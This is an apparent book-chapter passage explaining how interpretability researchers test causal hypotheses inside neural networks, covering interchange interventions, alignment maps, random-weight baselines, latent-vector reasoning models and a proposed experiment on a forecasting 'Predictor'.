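Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, a, b and c. One hypothesis is that it computes (a + b) + c, storing a + b at some internal site before it adds c. An interchange intervention tests this by replacing the network's state at that site with its state on another input:

1. The experimenter runs the network on a source input of 4, 5, 6 and records the activations at the site. If the hypothesis is right, they represent 9.
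2. She runs the network on a base input of 1, 2, 3, which would normally give 6, but overwrites the site with the recorded activations.
3. She lets the network finish. The hypothesis predicts 9 + 3 = 12.

If the answer is still 6, the network probably doesn't use the site. If it is 15, the site may store the total of all three numbers.

An answer of 12 supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. A site that stored b + c would give 1 + 11 = 12, and one that stored a + c would give 10 + 2 = 12. The three hypotheses agree because each source number is 3 more than its counterpart in the base. With a source of 4, 6, 9, the answer would be 13 if the site stored a + b, 16 if it stored b + c, and 15 if it stored a + c, so this swap can distinguish them.

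Experimenters therefore use many pairs of inputs and measure interchange accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the graph predicts. A network could match about half of the predictions by luck on a yes-or-no task, but it would rarely match a predicted sum that way.

The experimenter also has to find where the network stores a quantity, which is often spread over many neurons. For example, if s = a + b, one neuron's activation might be s + 2c and another's 2s − c. The network adds three fifths of the first to one fifth of the second, which gives s + c. With the original source and base, swapping only the first neuron's activation gives 13.2 and swapping only the second's gives 7.8, so neither neuron seems to store s. But the first activation plus twice the second equals 5s, and swapping this combination while leaving c unchanged gives 12.

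Distributed alignment search looks for such combinations automatically. It learns a rotation of the activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates everything back. The rotation is an alignment map, which links the network's activations to the variables in the graph. Training adjusts the map to make the hypothesis succeed as often as possible, so a high score may be partly due to the map and not only to the network.

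### How a language model compared prices

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied an extended version of this search to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model had to output "yes" if a price was within a stated range and "no" otherwise. It was right 85 per cent of the time.

They compared four hypotheses about the procedure Alpaca used. All four procedures would answer every question correctly, so correct answers couldn't show which one it used. Under one hypothesis, the model first checks whether the price is above the lower limit. Suppose the base has a price of $4 and a range of $2 to $6, and the source has a price of $3 and a range of $5 to $9. The source price is below its lower limit, so transferring the result of that check to the base should change the answer from "yes" to "no".

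| What the model is supposed to compute first | Best interchange accuracy | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| The range, stored as a single item | 72% | about 60% |

The first two hypotheses did much better than the others. They are compatible, since the second only adds detail to the first. Each figure is the best result over several layers and many positions in the text, so the figures for all four hypotheses are somewhat inflated.

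The most convincing evidence came from new inputs, on which a map that fitted only the training examples would be unlikely to do well. Wu and colleagues learned a map for the first hypothesis using only the range from $5.49 to $8.49, then tested it on the range from $2.51 to $5.51. Interchange accuracy was 95 per cent, the same as the model's own accuracy on that range. For the second hypothesis, interchange accuracy was still 83 per cent when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

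They also applied the search to a network of the same design with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. The search scored at most 69 per cent, barely above the 66 per cent from always giving the most common answer, and its score fell to zero on the tests with new inputs.

Alpaca is now an old model, and comparing prices is a very simple task. But the study shows that researchers can test rival procedures inside a general-purpose language model, provided somebody has thought of the right one.

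### When the map does the work

Rotation is a fairly restrictive kind of map. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without it. They proved that, under five assumptions, some map aligns any network perfectly with any algorithm for the task. The assumptions are that:

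- the possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite;
- different inputs always produce different internal states;
- at every layer, some internal state leads to each possible answer;
- the network is large enough to match the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network solves the task.

The sum example shows roughly why this works. If every input has its own internal state, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the state, as a lookup table would. It can label the state for 4, 5, 6 with the number 9, even if the network never adds 4 and 5. After the swap, it can supply a state that makes the network output 12. The addition is then attributed to the network, although the map did it.

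A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that training will find it, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The hypothesis was that the model stores whether the giver is the person named first or second. If so, replacing that value with the one from a sentence where the person named first is the giver should change the answer to "Kristi".

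A flexible map reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy in networks with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently flexible map gave nearly perfect interchange accuracy from the start. A rotation-like linear map approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's ability. That pattern is a reason to prefer the linear map, although Sutter and colleagues admit they can't formally justify this intuition.

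Flexible maps don't always succeed in practice. In a simpler task, comparing pairs of numbers, one hypothesis stayed near 50 per cent even with the flexible map, probably because the map was still too small. In the Pythia experiment, a map trained on one set of names did poorly on sentences with different names. As with Alpaca, testing on new inputs showed that the map had learned the examples instead of the computation.

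Restricting the map to linear combinations avoids the trivial result, but it assumes that the network stores information linearly, and there is good evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways. A linear map could therefore miss a genuine variable, but allowing more flexible maps can create false ones. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these risks. A sensible precaution is to report interchange accuracy for several levels of flexibility, each with a random network for comparison, so that readers can see how much of the score depends on the map.

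### Many explanations for one small network

Even with simple maps, several explanations can remain possible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

A program can compute XOR in many ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is true but not both, or it can check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on the network. Both passed, with a total of 159 ways of matching them to the network's neurons with perfect interchange accuracy. This problem is worse than the ambiguous swap in the sum, because using more pairs of inputs wouldn't remove it.

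They also started from the network instead of from an algorithm, looking for parts that could compute XOR on their own. They found 85, with an average of about 536 possible interpretations per part.

Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and neurons from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, perhaps because this left less spare capacity. Language models compute far more than XOR, so these counts may not apply to them. Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models to show why.

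They also consider whether an explanation has to be unique. One explanation may be enough if it predicts what a network will do and lets people control it. Suppose an operator only wants to know whether changing a Predictor's internal state for "C works" changes its forecast by the right amount. She can use any match between the graph and the network that passes this test on inputs like hers. A user who wants to know what that state represents also has to test cases where C works but pharmacologists wouldn't endorse it, or the reverse, because a state representing "pharmacologists would endorse C" might pass the first test.

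### Comparing with a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. This was a statistical error caused by making a great many comparisons without correcting for their number.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same weakness. They replaced all the weights in BERT, an early language model, with random numbers, then gave it 300 film reviews. A simple probe trained on its activations still predicted better than chance whether a review was positive. The randomized network had learned nothing about films or language, but different words produced different activations, which the probe could use.

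Their remedy is to apply the same method to many randomised networks. Suppose the experimenter uses B of them, and k score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value, which estimates how often a random network would do so well, is

(1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one of them matches the trained network, the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

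Many apparent discoveries failed the comparison. Every layer of the trained BERT predicted the tone of film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. This doesn't show that BERT has no representation of tone, because with only 20 random networks, a layer had to beat all of them to count as significantly better. The comparison can also confirm a finding. The middle layers predicted parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, significantly better than the random networks did.

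These experiments used probes, which show that information is present but not that the network uses it. Comparing a network with a randomly weighted one works equally well for interchange accuracy, and the 69 per cent for the random version of Alpaca's network is an early example. Méloux and colleagues call this comparison "a very low bar", since a network could easily beat random weights without following the proposed graph.

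They also want researchers to report how uncertain an explanation is. A Bayesian version would assign a probability to each candidate explanation and update it after each intervention. If two algorithms fit a network equally well, both would remain probable, much as A→B and B→A do with only survey data. Researchers could also use the probabilities to choose the next swap. For the sum, they would choose a source such as 4, 6, 9, where the hypotheses make different predictions.

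### Models that reason in vectors

Internal tests matter even more for models that have no written reasoning to check. An ordinary language model turns its internal state into a word, adds the word to the text and continues from there. A latent reasoning model continues without producing a word. In Coconut, a well-known example, the network's final internal state, a vector of several hundred numbers or more, becomes the next input directly. After a few such steps, the model writes its answer in words. Training starts with written reasoning and gradually replaces it with these vectors. A similar model, CODI, learns to compress written reasoning into vectors by imitating a version of itself that writes the steps out.

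Vectors can carry more information than single words, and a few of them can replace a long rationale. But Coconut always produces the same vectors for the same question, so it doesn't give a probability distribution over lines of reasoning. *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (Tu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds one with NF-CoT, a model that draws each vector at random from a bell-shaped distribution that depends on the question and the earlier vectors. The vectors are then latent variables in the same sense as the rationales for compound D, and the model can calculate exactly how probable each sequence of them is.

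NF-CoT solved an average of 68.8 per cent of problems across five programming benchmarks, compared with 55.8 per cent for the model it started from. Tu and colleagues also tested ordinary training on the same data on four of the benchmarks, where the original model averaged 65.3 per cent, ordinary training 67.5 per cent and NF-CoT 80.0 per cent. The vectors can be decoded into text, but Tu and colleagues don't treat that text as a faithful explanation.

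Other researchers have found patterns in the vectors that look like reasoning. When Coconut searches for a route through a network of linked facts, its vectors seem to represent several possible routes at first and only the correct one later. When CODI does arithmetic, its vectors can often be decoded into the intermediate results. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these patterns cause the answers. It comes from the same research group as the XOR and dead salmon papers, so the three papers' warnings aren't fully independent.

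They trained small models based on GPT-2 separately for each task. The most important comparison was with a model that had the same training schedule as Coconut but used fixed placeholders instead of vectors passed from step to step. This model showed the same search pattern as Coconut, and its placeholder positions yielded correct intermediate results more often than CODI's vectors did. These patterns therefore can't be evidence for the step-by-step reasoning that was supposed to produce them.

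Next, they removed the vectors or placeholders altogether. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Route-finding | Without vectors | Arithmetic | Without vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, training stages mixed | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Placeholders | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Coconut needed its vectors for arithmetic but not for route-finding, the task on which researchers had reported its search pattern. The version with mixed training stages did better at arithmetic without the vectors.

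Removing a vector doesn't show what it did when present, because the network may have another way to reach the answer. Aswal and colleagues therefore also ran a model on one question, then on another with a different answer, and copied activations from the first run into the second, much as in an interchange intervention. In route-finding, copying the vectors did almost nothing to restore the first answer. In arithmetic, copying all the vectors restored it better than copying activations from any other part of the input, for both versions of Coconut and for CODI. So the vectors did influence the mixed version's arithmetic, and apparently made it worse.

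Aswal and colleagues conclude that influence is a matter of degree. Even in route-finding, they could change the answers of Coconut and the placeholder model by greatly amplifying the parts of the vectors that affect the answer most. This is weaker evidence than the swaps, because multiplying an activation by up to 100 can put a network in a state it would never reach by itself. The models were also small and used only six vectors, so larger models may behave differently.

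The swaps measured how much the vectors matter, but didn't test whether each vector has the role that a particular graph assigns to it. A system that presents its latent statements as reasons would have to pass that harder test.

### The experiment a Predictor would need

Suppose a trained Predictor gives the trial of compound C a 0.48 chance of success in a single pass, and its trace includes "C lowers blood pressure" with a probability of 0.63. Changing the statement in the context from true to false shows how the Predictor responds to the written statement, but not whether the single pass used an internal estimate of whether C works.

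The experimenter first has to turn the stated graph into a hypothesis about the computation. In the graph of the world, an arrow runs from "C works" to the pharmacologist's assertion. Inside the Predictor, information should flow the other way, from the recorded assertion to an estimate q of the probability that C works, and from q to the forecast. With the chances of success from the running example, the forecast should be

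0.7q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.6q.

She then trains a restricted map on a set of other compounds to look for a site that stores q. For the test, she uses a base context in which a pharmacologist has endorsed C, and source contexts about compounds that were not used to train the map.

In one source, the pharmacologist could have endorsed a compound but didn't, so q is about 0.10. Transferring the state at the site should lower the forecast for C from 0.48 to 0.16. If the forecast doesn't change, either the Predictor doesn't use the site or it has a second copy of the estimate elsewhere.

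A fall to 0.16 would still be ambiguous, because a site that stored only "the pharmacologist endorsed it" would produce the same fall. A better source is a compound whose pharmacologist is known to have been paid to endorse it, which leaves q at 0.30. If the site stores the probability that the compound works, the forecast for C should fall to 0.28. If it stores only the endorsement, the forecast should stay at 0.48, since both compounds were endorsed.

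The swap also shouldn't change the forecast for an unrelated compound, or the forecast for C if the context says that the hospital's monitors always show a fall in blood pressure. Because the forecasts are probabilities, the experimenter would measure how far each one is from the graph's prediction instead of counting exact matches. She would repeat the search on Predictors with random weights, and test the map on paraphrases and translations of the statement.

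No results from this experiment on a Predictor appear to be public. Researchers could first try the experiment on an existing language model, running the same swaps before and after training it further with the Scientist AI's objective. Comparing the results would show whether the training made the model's forecasts depend more on the statements in its explanations.
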